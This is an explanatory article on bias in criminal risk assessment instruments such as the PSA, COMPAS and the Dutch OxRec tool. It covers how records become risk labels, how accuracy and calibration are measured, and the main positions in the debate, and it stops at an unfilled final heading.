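# Bias in criminal risk assessment instruments and the meaning of "high risk" and "low risk"

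## How a criminal record becomes a risk label

Risk assessment in criminal justice means estimating how likely a person is to reoffend, be arrested again or miss a court date. Judges consult these estimates when setting bail or sentencing, parole boards when considering release, and probation officers when deciding how closely to supervise someone. In the United States the practice dates back to at least the 1930s and for decades relied on the expert judgement of psychologists, social workers and probation officers, as The Appeal's *Risk Assessment* recounts. Many agencies have since adopted risk instruments, which are fixed sets of questions and weights that turn facts about a person into a score. Decision makers often see that score as a risk label, a word such as "low", "medium" or "high" that stands for a range of scores.

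Risk assessment instruments are now routine. Close to two-thirds of US jurisdictions used one for pretrial decisions, according to a 2019 survey cited in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023). In 2017, 14 states passed laws to introduce, regulate or develop them.

People who argue about bias in risk assessment instruments often have different faults in mind. One critic may mean that police records overstate what some groups did, and another that judges take "high risk" to mean something much worse than the number behind it. Telling these faults apart requires some knowledge of how a police record becomes the label a judge sees.

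### From record to recommendation

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the foundation Arnold Ventures developed, is used only in deciding whether to release a person awaiting trial and on what conditions. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works*, it uses nine facts about the person's age, current charge and record. The recorded events that developers design an instrument to predict are called outcomes, and the PSA has three: a missed court hearing, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offence. It gives a score from 1 to 6 for each of the first two and a yes-or-no warning, called a flag, for the third. The PSA is still in use. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) tested it across New Mexico's judicial districts.

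Ray Dalton, an invented defendant, is 22. Police in New Orleans arrest him after a fight outside a bar and book him into jail for assault, a misdemeanour. He is already awaiting trial for shoplifting. He has one conviction, for driving on a suspended licence. Fourteen months ago he missed a hearing in that case, so the judge issued a warrant.

Before Dalton first appears in court, an intake specialist from the court's pretrial service completes the PSA, following the procedure in Orleans Parish Criminal District Court's *Public Safety Assessment Bench Card* (2024). Every jurisdiction must use the same definitions of the nine facts, which Arizona Judicial Branch's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) gives in detail. Staff work from official records alone. They count Dalton's driving conviction because the offence carries a possible jail term, but leave out anything he did as a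 juvenile. They count the missed hearing because the court issued a warrant, and would leave it out if the court had not responded. If Dalton explains that he was in hospital that day, staff still count it, though they can mention the explanation to the judge.

Each fact is then worth a number of points that depends on the outcome being predicted. Under the scoring tables in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), Dalton's record scores as follows. A dash means the fact doesn't count toward that score.

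| Recorded fact | Missed hearing | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Earlier charge still pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed hearing in the past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| Total points | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Result | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | Flag: yes |

The last row depends on cut-offs, the scores at which the result changes. The cut-off for the violence flag is four points. Dalton has no conviction for violence but reaches four points, two from the assault charge and one each from the shoplifting case and the driving conviction.

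The points come from statistics on past defendants. Developers take a large set of old cases with known outcomes and measure how strongly each fact is associated with the outcome. For the PSA, they used logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes (Stanford Law School, 2019). This method gives each fact an odds ratio, which measures how much the odds of the outcome rise when the fact is present. The developers rounded these ratios to make scoring easier.

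Each locality writes its own table that converts risk scores into recommended conditions of release. In the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, a 4 for missed hearings and a 5 for new arrests put Dalton at Risk Level 4 of 5, and the violence flag raises him to Level 5. The recommendation at that level is a detention hearing and, if the judge releases him, maximum supervision with at least three meetings a month. Without the old warrant, his scores would have been 3 and 4, and he would have ended at Level 4, where the recommendation is release under intensive supervision.

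So far nobody has called Dalton "high risk". The PSA produces numbers and a flag, and the labels come from local policy. One Utah matrix, the Utah State Courts' *Pretrial Release Conditions Matrix*, applies "high risk" to release levels 4 and 5. Some defendants may be at level 5, the top level, because of their charge rather than their score, since the Utah State Courts also keep a list of charges that move a defendant straight there. The sample report in the Montana Court Administrator's Office's *Montana Pretrial Public Safety Assessment* instead describes a new-arrest score of 3 as "75% Likely Arrest-Free".

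Finally, the judge reads the recommendation alongside the facts of the case. In New Orleans, as elsewhere, the judge does not have to follow it.

### COMPAS and relative scores

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is commercial software that Northpointe, now Equivant, first developed in 1998. Prisons, jails, probation and parole services use it to place and supervise people, and some courts use it at sentencing. It has long been the subject of a dispute over race. Its inputs go well beyond the PSA's. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) describes them as criminal history, drug use, criminal associates, early delinquency, and problems with work and schooling. The outcome for its main scale, general recidivism, was a new misdemeanour or felony within two years. Results are given as deciles from 1 to 10, and a sample printout from Northpointe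 has the words Low, Medium and High above the bars.

The software assigns a decile by ranking a person's raw score against the scores of a norm group, a reference population of people in the justice system. A decile of 8 means the person scored higher than roughly 70% of that group. Deciles 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high, so about three in ten members of the norm group will be "high risk" on a given scale, whatever their actual rate of reoffending. Northpointe offers eight norm groups, four for each sex, and warns in its guide that if a group contains mostly people at low risk of violence, people whose risk is not high can receive high deciles.

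Much of a person's score on the violence scale depends on age. Northpointe gives the example of a man of 51 with five past arrests for violence or weapons, the first at 33. His score falls in decile 3, which is labeled low risk. If he were 25 and his first arrest had come at 16, he would be in decile 8, which is labeled high risk.

The COMPAS violence scale multiplies each of five items by a weight and adds the results. COMPAS is typical in this respect. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) found that most risk instruments in use rest on older statistical methods, although public discussion tends to treat them as artificial intelligence. Machine learning, in which a computer searches through many possible formulas for the one that predicts best, was so rare that they could identify only one real application, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Courts may not lose much by using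 the older methods. Of the studies reviewed in *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts*, seven tried a plain linear model, and it performed best in five of them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that this is probably because a handful of facts about age and record contains few complicated patterns for a computer to find.

### How researchers measure accuracy

Suppose an instrument scores 1,000 people, all of them are released, and researchers count new arrests over the next two years. The figures are invented.

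| | New arrest | No new arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "high risk" | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Not labelled "high risk" | 100 | 600 | 700 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of the population in which the outcome occurs, here 200 in 1,000, or 20%. The positive predictive value is the share of people labelled "high risk" who later have the outcome, here 100 of 300, or 33%. For the PSA's violence flag, it is about one in ten, based on figures in The Champion's *Making Sense of Pretrial Risk Assessments*. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome who were labelled "high risk", here 200 of 800, or 25%. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome who were not labelled "high risk", here 100 of 200, or 50%.

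The first two error figures are easy to confuse because both count the same 200 people. They make up 67% of everyone labeled "high risk" but only 25% of everyone who was not arrested. Someone can therefore make the instrument look bad or good by choosing which figure to quote.

An instrument is well calibrated when the risks it states match the rates observed. Of people given a 20% chance of an outcome, about 20 in 100 should have it. The instrument in the table would have been perfectly calibrated if it had put the chance of a new arrest at one in three for the "high risk" group and one in seven for everyone else. Even then, two out of three "high risk" people would have had no new arrest.

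Researchers seldom check calibration, the match between predicted and observed reoffending rates. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 36 validation studies from seven countries, and only two of them reported calibration. Both tested Static-99, which is used for men convicted of sexual offences. It predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as researchers observed in one study and 1.3 times as many in the other.

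What nearly every study does report is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen person without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Recent reviews give similar figures at each stage of the process:

| Review | Instruments | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Desmarais and colleagues (2021) | Six used before trial, including the PSA and COMPAS | 0.64 to 0.73 |
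| Fazel and colleagues (2022) | Sentencing, independent studies of more than 500 people | 0.57 to 0.75 |
| Burghart (2025) | Used by police, 29 studies | 0.67 on average |

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take the range for pretrial instruments from *Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments*, by Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues (2021). The police figure comes from Burghart's *Risk assessment at the policing stage* (2025), which summarizes a meta-analysis covering 256,125 people. Machine learning does not do much better, with values from 0.69 to 0.82 in the studies listed in *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts*.

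Desmarais and colleagues called their results mostly "good to excellent", while Fazel and colleagues described an overlapping range of results as "poor to moderate". There are reasons to prefer the less favourable description, at least for sentencing. Fazel and colleagues judged 14 of the 16 larger independent studies to be at high risk of bias in their methods, and both they and Burghart found that instruments get better results when their own developers test them.

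An AUC of about 0.7 means that if one person who was later rearrested and one who was not are randomly chosen, the first will have the higher score about seven times in ten, so the scores do help rank people by risk. In a 2012 study of COMPAS among people on probation, New York State's Division of Criminal Justice Services (DCJS) found an AUC of 0.71. Rearrest rates were 16.9% in the low band, 32.7% in the medium band and 53.8% in the high band.

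But a judge assesses one defendant, not a pair, and wants to know how likely that person is to be arrested again. The AUC does not measure that probability. It also doesn't show what share of "high risk" people go on to have the outcome, where the cut-off lies, or whether the stated probabilities are right. If new arrests became rarer and the instrument ranked people just as well as before, the AUC would stay the same while the positive predictive value fell.

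The AUC is not an error rate either, although people often read it as one. The Champion, a magazine for defence lawyers, wrongly infers from AUCs of 0.6 to 0.7 that even the best instruments "err 30 to 40 percent of the time". In the invented table the errors do come to 30% (200 false positives and 100 false negatives), but a different cut-off would change that total without changing the AUC. A court that labelled nobody "high risk" would be wrong about only 200 people in 1,000, which is a lower error rate than the instrument's, even though the court's rule would have an AUC of only 0.5.

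### Where bias can enter

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, argue that "biased data" is too broad a diagnosis to be useful, and sort the faults of prediction systems by the stage at which each arises. For a risk instrument the stages are these:

- Inputs: the arrests, convictions and missed hearings that stand for a person's past conduct.
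- Outcome: the recorded event that developers choose to predict. Rearrest, for instance, is a proxy, a recorded event that stands in for reoffending, which nobody can observe in full.
- The sample of people observed: developers can follow people whom courts released, and cannot see what detained people would have done.
- Cut-off: the score at which "medium" turns into "high", or a flag from no to yes.
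- Wording: the choice between "high risk", "Risk Level 5" and a percentage, and between the chance of failure and the chance of success.
- Reading: what a judge or an officer takes the result to mean, and does with it.

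## The main positions on risk instruments and their labels

Faults can enter at any of these stages, but it is less clear how much a fault at one stage matters to the others. For example, critics disagree about whether it is still worth checking if an instrument treats groups equally, or finding better words for its results, when police records misstate what people did. This kind of disagreement largely explains why some critics want to repair risk instruments and others want courts to stop using them.

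### Bias in layers

Eckhouse, Lum and colleagues (2018), in *Layers of Bias*, sort the problems into three layers. The top layer is whether the instrument treats groups fairly, and which statistical definition of fairness to use, since the definitions conflict. The middle layer is the data. A justice system that treats racial groups unequally produces biased records, which affect both the scores and the outcomes researchers use to check them, so it may be impossible to measure the bias. The bottom layer is the moral question of whether it is fair to decide what happens to one person based on how a group behaved.

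They argue that each layer depends on those beneath it, and that without assurances about the lower layers, "the fairness of the top layers is irrelevant". If they are right, much of the technical work on fairness has to wait until the other two questions are settled.

An instrument that predicts arrest can be perfectly calibrated and still give different risks to two groups that offend equally often. In an invented example, two neighbourhoods, Northside and Southside, each have 1,000 people on release, of whom 200 commit a new offence. Police catch half of the offenders in Northside and a quarter of those in Southside, so they make 100 arrests in Northside and 50 in Southside. The instrument will be perfectly calibrated if it gives people in Northside a risk of 10% and people in Southside a risk of 5%.

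A second instrument that gives everyone a 5% risk would fail the calibration test in Northside, where police arrest twice as many people as it predicts, but it would correctly treat the neighbourhoods as equally risky. Anyone who saw only the test results would choose the wrong instrument. This example supports the view of Eckhouse and colleagues that passing the test is no evidence of fairness in the sense that matters.

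But "irrelevant" is too strong once researchers know anything about the police. If they could establish that an offender in Northside is between one and two times as likely to be arrested as an offender in Southside, then the true risk in Northside must also be between one and two times that in Southside. An instrument that put it at three times would be unfair on any assumption within that range, and a calibration test would help to expose the unfairness. A flaw in the data therefore makes the instrument's fairness uncertain, to a degree that depends on what people can find out about the flaw and on which outcome is being predicted. Courts record missed hearings themselves, whereas new arrests depend partly on where the police are looking.

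The moral layer includes the belief that a court may never jail a person because of what similar people did. Someone who holds this belief will not care whether an instrument spreads its errors evenly, just as an opponent of the death penalty would still object to even-handed executions. The top layer is therefore irrelevant to that person, at least for decisions about jail. The objection is much weaker when a score only decides who gets a text message before a hearing. It also applies to judges, because a judge who thinks that young men with pending charges tend to get into trouble is reasoning from a group too.

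### The case for dropping instruments

Some researchers conclude that courts should stop using pretrial instruments altogether. Barabas, Dinakar, Doyle and colleagues (2019) made this argument in *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns* to a commission of the Illinois Supreme Court that was reviewing pretrial practice.

They start from the law, which requires a judge to choose the least restrictive conditions that will bring the defendant back to court and keep other people safe. The relevant risks are therefore flight and serious harm. Instruments mostly predict something broader. Colorado's pretrial instrument, for example, treated any new criminal filing as a danger to public safety, including filings for traffic stops and municipal offences. Other instruments combine missed hearings and new arrests into a single risk of "pretrial failure", although these problems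 call for very different remedies, such as reminders for people who forget court dates and stay-away orders to protect victims.

Predicting only violence raises a different problem because violence before trial is rare. In the data behind the PSA, 92% of people with the violence flag had no arrest for a violent crime, compared with 98% of people without it. Barabas and colleagues add that the records reflect unequal treatment by police, prosecutors and courts. They believe these problems have no technical fix, and they recommend other reforms.

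The weakest step in their argument is the claim that if developers calibrated these instruments to be as accurate as possible, the instruments would predict that nobody will commit a violent crime. That is true of yes-or-no predictions but not of probabilities. An instrument that gave a probability of 8% to the flagged group and 2% to everyone else would be perfectly calibrated on these figures, and a judge could learn from it that one group is four times as likely as the other to be arrested for violence. The figures are still a reason not to present an 8% chance as a warning.

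The Pretrial Justice Institute, a reform organisation, once promoted risk instruments but came out against them in 2020. Its paper *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) repeats several of the points above and adds two about what happens after scoring.

Researchers or local officials set the cut-off between "medium" and "high" risk, sometimes taking into account how full the jail is. In the top band of Ohio's pretrial instrument, 29% of people missed court or had a new arrest, compared with 37% in the top band of Virginia's. Most people in both bands did neither, and the institute objects to calling them risky when they are so likely to succeed. California's counties used different instruments, so two similar people a few miles apart could receive different treatment.

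The institute also found no research showing that particular conditions of release suit people with particular scores, a problem that would remain even if the scores were perfect. A court that learns Dalton's score still has no evidence that three meetings a month will keep him out of trouble. But many counties charge fees for pretrial services, and a missed appointment can send a person back to jail.

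The institute also objects to how instruments treat missed hearings. They count Dalton's absence for a day in hospital the same as fleeing abroad, yet only about 3% of people released on felony charges fail to appear and are still missing a year later.

The institute wants to replace instruments with a law that makes few people eligible for detention, a full hearing for each of them, and help for everyone else in getting to court. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Pretrial Risk Assessments* calls for much the same, along with an end to secured money bail, which keeps people in jail until they can put up money or property. These proposals matter to the argument because if a state dropped its instrument and left judges' powers as they were, a judge would still have to guess what Dalton might do.

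### Instruments against unaided judges

Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021) replied to the institute in *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* that judges will assess risk with or without an instrument, because the law requires them to consider danger and the chance of a missed hearing. On this view, the fair comparison is with a judge who usually has a few minutes to skim a file, and an instrument is worth having if it improves on that judge's assessment.

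On bias, they likewise reply that judges see the same skewed arrest records as the instrument and may add prejudices of their own. They add that, unlike with a judge, anyone can see how much weight an instrument gives a past conviction, and its developers can change that weight. This is a good argument for the PSA, whose points are public, but a weaker one for instruments that companies keep secret. Slobogin (2025) recounts in *Proving the Future in Criminal Cases* that Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed a developer to withhold its method as a trade secret even though a trial court had used the results at sentencing.

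The preference for formulas over experts is almost a century old. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, traces it to the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who worked with the Illinois parole board in the 1920s. Burgess listed 21 facts about each prisoner, such as age, type of offence and whether he had held a job, and counted how many were favourable. He then compared this count with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists for 1,000 men who had come before the board.

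| | Correct when predicting success on parole | Correct when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's count | 86% | 51% |

The count did at least as well as either psychiatrist on both measures. It also gave a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain". Burgess hoped the count would make parole more liberal and less political.

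In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl used this and other studies to make a general case for statistical prediction, and later reviews supported him. Recht describes one review of 136 comparisons in which formulas were clearly more accurate in 46%, experts were clearly more accurate in fewer than 6%, and the two were about equally accurate in the rest. In another review, of 48 comparisons, formulas were more accurate in 52% and experts in 10%. Because ties are common, the safest conclusion is that formulas are seldom less accurate than experts.

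Recht thinks the way researchers score predictions largely explains why formulas beat judges. Researchers score both by their average success, and a formula built from past averages is close to the best way to score well on that measure. If ten men have identical files and police will arrest three of them, a formula that predicts "no arrest" for all ten is right seven times. A judge who picks three of the men as likely to be arrested will be right 5.8 times on average. To beat the formula, the judge must know something that is not in the files.

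Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on nine Fridays out of ten but has just broken his leg. A person would notice the broken leg, which a table of past Fridays would not include. Meehl accepted this but insisted on counting how often people are right when they make such exceptions. In criminal justice, the results have not favoured the experts. Slobogin cites research in which evaluators who adjusted an instrument's result often made it less accurate, sometimes because they counted a criminal record again when it was already in the score.

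Meehl's result applies only to questions with a short list of possible answers, where the expert and the formula have the same data and only average accuracy matters. A bail hearing fits that description to the extent that the court is trying to predict an arrest. But the result cannot show that average accuracy is the right standard for a court that owes each defendant a decision on his own case.

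Newer experiments compare ordinary people's predictions with those of instruments. Slobogin describes one by Dressel and Farid (2018), in which people who read short descriptions of defendants were right about 62% of the time and COMPAS about 65%. Critics of instruments emphasized this result. However, the descriptions contained only a few facts, all closely linked to reoffending, and participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. When Lin and colleagues (2020) removed the feedback, people did much worse than the instrument. When they also added more detail to the descriptions, people did only slightly better than chance. Judges rarely learn whether their predictions were right and work from messy files, so their position looks more like the second experiment, although neither experiment tested judges.

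Desmarais and colleagues want local testing, full disclosure to the defendant and a presumption that people are released before trial. They do not defend every instrument, and they say courts should stop using instruments in pretrial decisions if the evidence supports the critics' concerns and no remedy exists. They also point out that studies of instruments provide much of the evidence that few released defendants, typically no more than 3%, are arrested for violence, a figure that defence lawyers can cite to a judge.

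Law360's *Risk Assessment Tools Are Not A Failed 'Minority Report'* offers another reply to the critics, arguing that the instruments estimate relative rather than absolute risk and so should be judged by how well they rank people. This may justify the scores, but it doesn't justify the labels, because "high risk" sounds like a claim that a defendant will probably hurt someone, and a ranking can show only that he is riskier than most defendants.

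### Changing the words and the response

Scurich (2018), in *The case against categorical risk estimates*, objects to labels such as "high risk", which judges and practitioners like and the handbooks of some widely used instruments require. He points out that there is no agreed level of risk that "high risk" stands for, and that sorting estimates into categories does not improve prediction. His deeper objection is that a category contains a value judgement the reader cannot see.

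Suppose a court detains everyone whose chance of a violent arrest is at or above a cut-off. If the cut-off is 50%, then among people right at it, the court detains one person who would have had no such arrest for each one who would. If the cut-off is 10%, it detains nine such people for each one who would. The court can use statistics to identify the people at 10%, but not to decide whether preventing one violent arrest justifies nine needless detentions. Scurich argues that this choice belongs to the jury and not to a scientist. Northpointe made a choice of this kind when it set the cut-offs for COMPAS, and a judge who sees only the risk label cannot tell what trade-off it made.

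Replacing the word with a number does not make the choice go away, of course. Somebody must still decide whether 10% is enough, and one judge may say yes where another says no. Slobogin's answer is to have the law decide. He would bar experts from calling a risk "high", "medium" or "low" unless the word is tied to a probability or some other identifiable standard. An expert with a statistical instrument would instead give the range of reoffending among people who share the defendant's characteristics, and name the offence, the period and the conditions of release. For Dalton that might be: of people with his age, charge and record, 6% to 10% are arrested for a violent offence within six months if released without supervision. (The figures are invented.)

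That sentence would be hard to fill in for most instruments. Many make predictions over two years or more, though pretrial detention is usually much shorter, and many count simple assault as violence. Slobogin wants legislatures to define which harm matters, over what period and at what probability, much as they already define which acts deserve punishment. Garrett and Monahan (2020), in *Judging Risk*, similarly call for clearer reporting to judges and for rules on how judges use that information.

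Mayson (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, doubts that any change to the instruments can solve the problem of race, because all prediction reflects the past. If police arrested black people more often than white people in the past, an accurate forecast of arrest will be higher for black people. Dropping inputs that track race, or adjusting scores until the groups match, distorts that reflection. Unaided judges also base their predictions on the past, but reflect it less clearly. Mayson notes that Eckhouse and colleagues themselves see substantial evidence that defendants of colour fare worse in decisions made without instruments.

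She asks instead for what she calls "predictive honesty", which has three requirements:

- People with the same statistical risk get the same score, whatever their race.
- As far as possible, a given score means the same average risk in every racial group.
- The instrument ranks people equally well in every racial group, so its AUC is the same in each.

An instrument can meet all three and still have a higher false positive rate for black defendants if their base rate is higher. This troubles Mayson less if a high score leads to help rather than restraint. She describes a federal court in eastern Pennsylvania, where she once volunteered, that helps people leaving prison with a medium to high risk of violent reoffending to find housing, work and treatment. Over eleven years, 15% of participants were arrested again or lost their parole, compared with 35.8% of similar people who did not enrol.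 The court reported these figures itself, and people who join such a programme may already be keener to stay out of trouble, so the programme may not account for the whole difference.

Honesty can also mean making no prediction. Mayson argues that if the records do not fairly represent serious crime, there is no basis for predicting it, and that easy access to data on "any arrest" does not make it an acceptable substitute. Her position is close to that of Eckhouse and colleagues, but she applies the rule to judges as firmly as to formulas. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission moved partly in this direction in 2018, when it concluded that it could not predict violence well enough to justify giving judges the scores.

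A more basic question is what risk could justify locking anyone up. In an earlier article, *Dangerous Defendants* (2018), Mayson proposed a principle of parity, under which the state may detain a defendant as dangerous only if it could also detain an equally dangerous person who faces no charge. Suppose Dalton and another 22-year-old man who was drinking in the same bar each have an 8% chance of a violent arrest in the coming months. No court would jail the other man for that risk. The law presumes Dalton innocent of the assault, so Mayson asks what gives the state more power over him than over the other man. A defender of pretrial detention could reply that a charge requires some evidence of a crime, and that a trial date limits how long detention can last. If Mayson is right, though, few pretrial risk scores could justify detention, and replacing "high risk" with a better phrase would be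 a fairly small reform.

### Where the positions part

The camps agree on more than their titles suggest. Mayson and Slobogin both endorsed the open letter on which Desmarais and colleagues based their article, and Desmarais and colleagues explicitly agree with the Pretrial Justice Institute's vision of reform. No one in this debate denies that racial bias affects official records. They disagree about whether those records still show enough about a person's conduct to be worth scoring, and whether a new arrest can be used as a proxy for a new offence.

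They also disagree about fairness between groups. Mayson accepts unequal false positive rates, which other critics treat as the clearest sign of bias. And they draw different conclusions from the same error figures. Barabas and colleagues consider the flag discredited because 92% of flagged defendants had no violent arrest, while a defender of ranking points out that the flagged group has four times the usual risk.

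Scurich's argument depends partly on how readers interpret the labels, which experiments can test. Whether a group's rate should count for or against one of its members is partly a moral question, so people who agree on every statistic can still disagree about it. The argument for using instruments instead of leaving judges unaided depends on judges acting on the scores they receive.

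## Do the inputs measure a person's conduct?

Whether official records are accurate enough to be worth scoring depends a good deal on the input.

Measurement error is the gap between a recorded value and the true one. If a clerk occasionally enters one conviction too many or too few, some scores come out too high and others too low, and the instrument becomes slightly less accurate for everyone. Systematic error is more dangerous because it pushes one group's scores in one direction.

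In Northside and Southside, the two neighbourhoods invented earlier, police catch half of the offenders and a quarter of them, respectively. If one man from each neighbourhood has committed four offences, the Northside man will have two arrests on his record, on average, and the Southside man will have one. An instrument that gives a point for every past arrest therefore gives the Northside man twice as many points for the same conduct. The extra point will look justified when researchers check the scores against new arrests.

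Age hardly has this problem, because a date of birth is easy to verify. A record of a missed hearing can be accurate and still mislead. The court correctly recorded Dalton's absence, but he was in hospital, so the absence isn't a sign that he avoids the court. Such errors can also affect some groups more than others. People who depend on buses, or who can't take a morning off work, will probably miss more hearings than people with cars and salaries, without being any more eager to avoid trial.

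### Charges that fall away

Police sometimes book a person on more charges, or more serious ones, than the evidence supports, a practice known as overbooking. This can affect a PSA score because the instrument counts the current charge and any pending charge, and staff complete it before the defendant first appears in court.

An officer's choice of charge can change the recommendation. Two of the four points behind Dalton's violence flag come from the assault. If the officer had written up the fight as disturbing the peace, Dalton would have had two points and no flag, and New Orleans would have recommended release under intensive supervision instead of a detention hearing. One of his other two points comes from the shoplifting case, in which he has not been convicted.

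Lum, Boudin and Price (2020), in *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool*, examined how booking charges that did not lead to a conviction affected the PSA's recommendations in a San Francisco pilot. Prosecutors had dropped these charges or the defendant had been acquitted. The charges had raised the recommended level of supervision in about 27% of cases.

That figure means that recommendations about release often rest on accusations that no court goes on to uphold. It doesn't measure how many charges were inflated, because prosecutors also drop well-founded ones, for instance when a witness disappears or the defendant pleads guilty to something else. It also doesn't show whether one group suffers more than another, which depends on whether officers overbook some people more readily. Staff could avoid relying on some of these accusations by waiting until a prosecutor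 has reviewed the charges, though defendants might then spend longer in jail before their first hearing.

### Convictions, and prediction within each group

One reply to these worries is that instruments should count convictions, as the PSA does for most of a person's past. A conviction requires a guilty plea or a finding of guilt, so counting convictions excludes arrests that led to neither. But it still misses offences that police never discovered. If courts convict 60% of the people arrested in each neighbourhood, the man from Northside will average 1.2 convictions and the man from Southside 0.6, which is still a ratio of two to one.

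Counting convictions therefore helps filter out weak accusations but does not correct for uneven policing. The effect of uneven policing varies by crime. Police usually learn of a robbery from the victim, but they find most drug possession by searching people, so a drug conviction depends more on whom they chose to search.

Another reply is that an imperfect record may still predict equally well for everyone. Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016) tested this in *Risk, Race, and Recidivism* by comparing the Post Conviction Risk Assessment scores of 34,794 black and white federal offenders in the United States with their later arrests. The instrument predicted new arrests strongly in both groups, and a given score meant essentially the same chance of arrest in each.

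Black offenders scored higher than white offenders on average, by a modest 0.34 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen black offender would outscore a randomly chosen white one about six times in ten. Criminal history accounted for 66% of the difference.

Skeem and Lowenkamp concluded that criminal history is not simply a proxy for race. If black offenders with longer records are later arrested more often than black offenders with shorter records, race cannot explain the difference, since everyone in the comparison is black. This rules out the crudest version of the criticism, that a score for criminal history is just a score for race.

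These results leave open whether the same record stands for the same conduct in both groups. In both Northside and Southside, men with more past arrests would go on to have more new ones, and a given number of arrests might predict much the same future, even though the police had recorded twice as much of what Northside's men did. So the results are good evidence about future arrests and much weaker evidence about past behaviour. They also imply that an agency that wants to narrow the gap in scores would mostly have to give criminal history less weight and accept any loss of accuracy.

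### OxRec in the Netherlands

All these arguments depend on staff recording the facts as the developers defined them and on the software applying the right weights. For years, neither happened with the main risk instrument in Dutch probation.

The three Dutch probation organisations, whose work includes advising prosecutors, judges and prisons about suspects and offenders, adopted the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool (OxRec) in 2018. Staff had to complete it for everyone they gave advice about, and they used it more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, the national inspectorate for justice and security, examined the tool in 2025. Its report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms", 2026), concluded that the probation service had never applied OxRec correctly.

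The instrument uses 13 facts about a person, including sex, age, length of detention, work, income, drug misuse and a score for the neighbourhood. Each fact adds to or subtracts from a total. For violent offences, for instance, drug misuse adds 0.4117 and being a woman subtracts 1.364. A formula converts the total into a percentage chance of reoffending within one or two years, which determines the risk label. For reoffending of any kind, a chance below 30% is low, 30% to 50% is medium and above 50% is high.

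The inspectors read the program code and found that it swapped the formulas for detained and non-detained people. As a result, the software underestimated the risk for people in detention and overestimated it for everyone else. It also treated people with less than six months in detention as if they had not been detained. By luck, this second mistake cancelled the first, so the software used the right formula for that group.

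The software also used the wrong weight for drug misuse when calculating general reoffending, 0.512 instead of 0.571. In the type of model behind OxRec, the correct weight means that drug misuse raises the rate of reoffending by about 77%, other things being equal, and the wrong one means about 67%. The software would have given a drug user whose chance of reoffending should have been 40% a figure of roughly 38%. This error is small compared with the swapped formulas, but both had been in the software since launch, and the service did not have enough tests to catch them.

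### Swedish weights and Dutch definitions

Other faults came from how the Dutch service had adapted the instrument, and correct code would not have fixed them. Researchers at Oxford had estimated the weights from 2001 to 2009 data on 37,100 Swedish prisoners. The service applied these weights to people who had never been in prison and to suspects who had not been convicted.

Before the launch, the service asked the developers to test OxRec on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012, and it greatly overstated their risk. The developers lowered everyone's prediction by the same factor so that the average matched the observed rate. This didn't change the relative weight OxRec gives each input. If being out of work matters less in the Netherlands than in Sweden, OxRec's predictions for unemployed people will still be too high compared with everyone else's.

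The AUC in the Dutch test was 0.68, down from 0.75 in Sweden. The coding errors did not contribute to that drop, because both figures come from research studies. The service did not repeat the test after 2018, so nobody knows how well OxRec ranked people in use with the formulas swapped.

Part of the drop may be due to the Dutch definitions, which differed from the Swedish ones for 11 of the 13 facts. In Sweden, a person counted as working if they had at least four hours of paid work a month. Dutch staff also counted volunteering and looking after children. An officer could therefore correctly record a mother as working under the Dutch definition and still get the wrong risk, because the weight for "working" came from people with wages. The developers thought the changed definitions and differences between the two populations might have made the predictions worse. The Dutch group had more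 drug use and more violent offences, yet reoffended less.

The original instrument also used migration background and severe mental illness, such as psychosis, but the Dutch version left both out. The service removed migration background because treating people differently by ethnicity would breach the Dutch constitution. The formula still needed a value, so everyone received 30.75% of the weight for a migrant, which was the share of migrants among the Swedish prisoners. The Dutch data did not cover severe mental illness, so risk was calculated as if no one had it. Officers could not enter such an illness, so the estimated risk was too low for people who had one.

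The Inspectorate argues that the service should have had all the weights re-estimated without mental illness and migration background, since each weight depends on the others. For mental illness this seems right, although it would not restore the missing information. For migration background it has a drawback. Suppose that migrants in the data reoffended more often and also tended to live in poorer neighbourhoods. In a formula estimated without migration background, the neighbourhood score would pick up some of the missing information and get a larger weight. Keeping the original weights and giving everyone the same fixed value for migration background looks like an odd shortcut, but it avoids this increase and so offers some protection against using neighbourhood as a proxy for ethnicity.

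### How many risk labels were wrong

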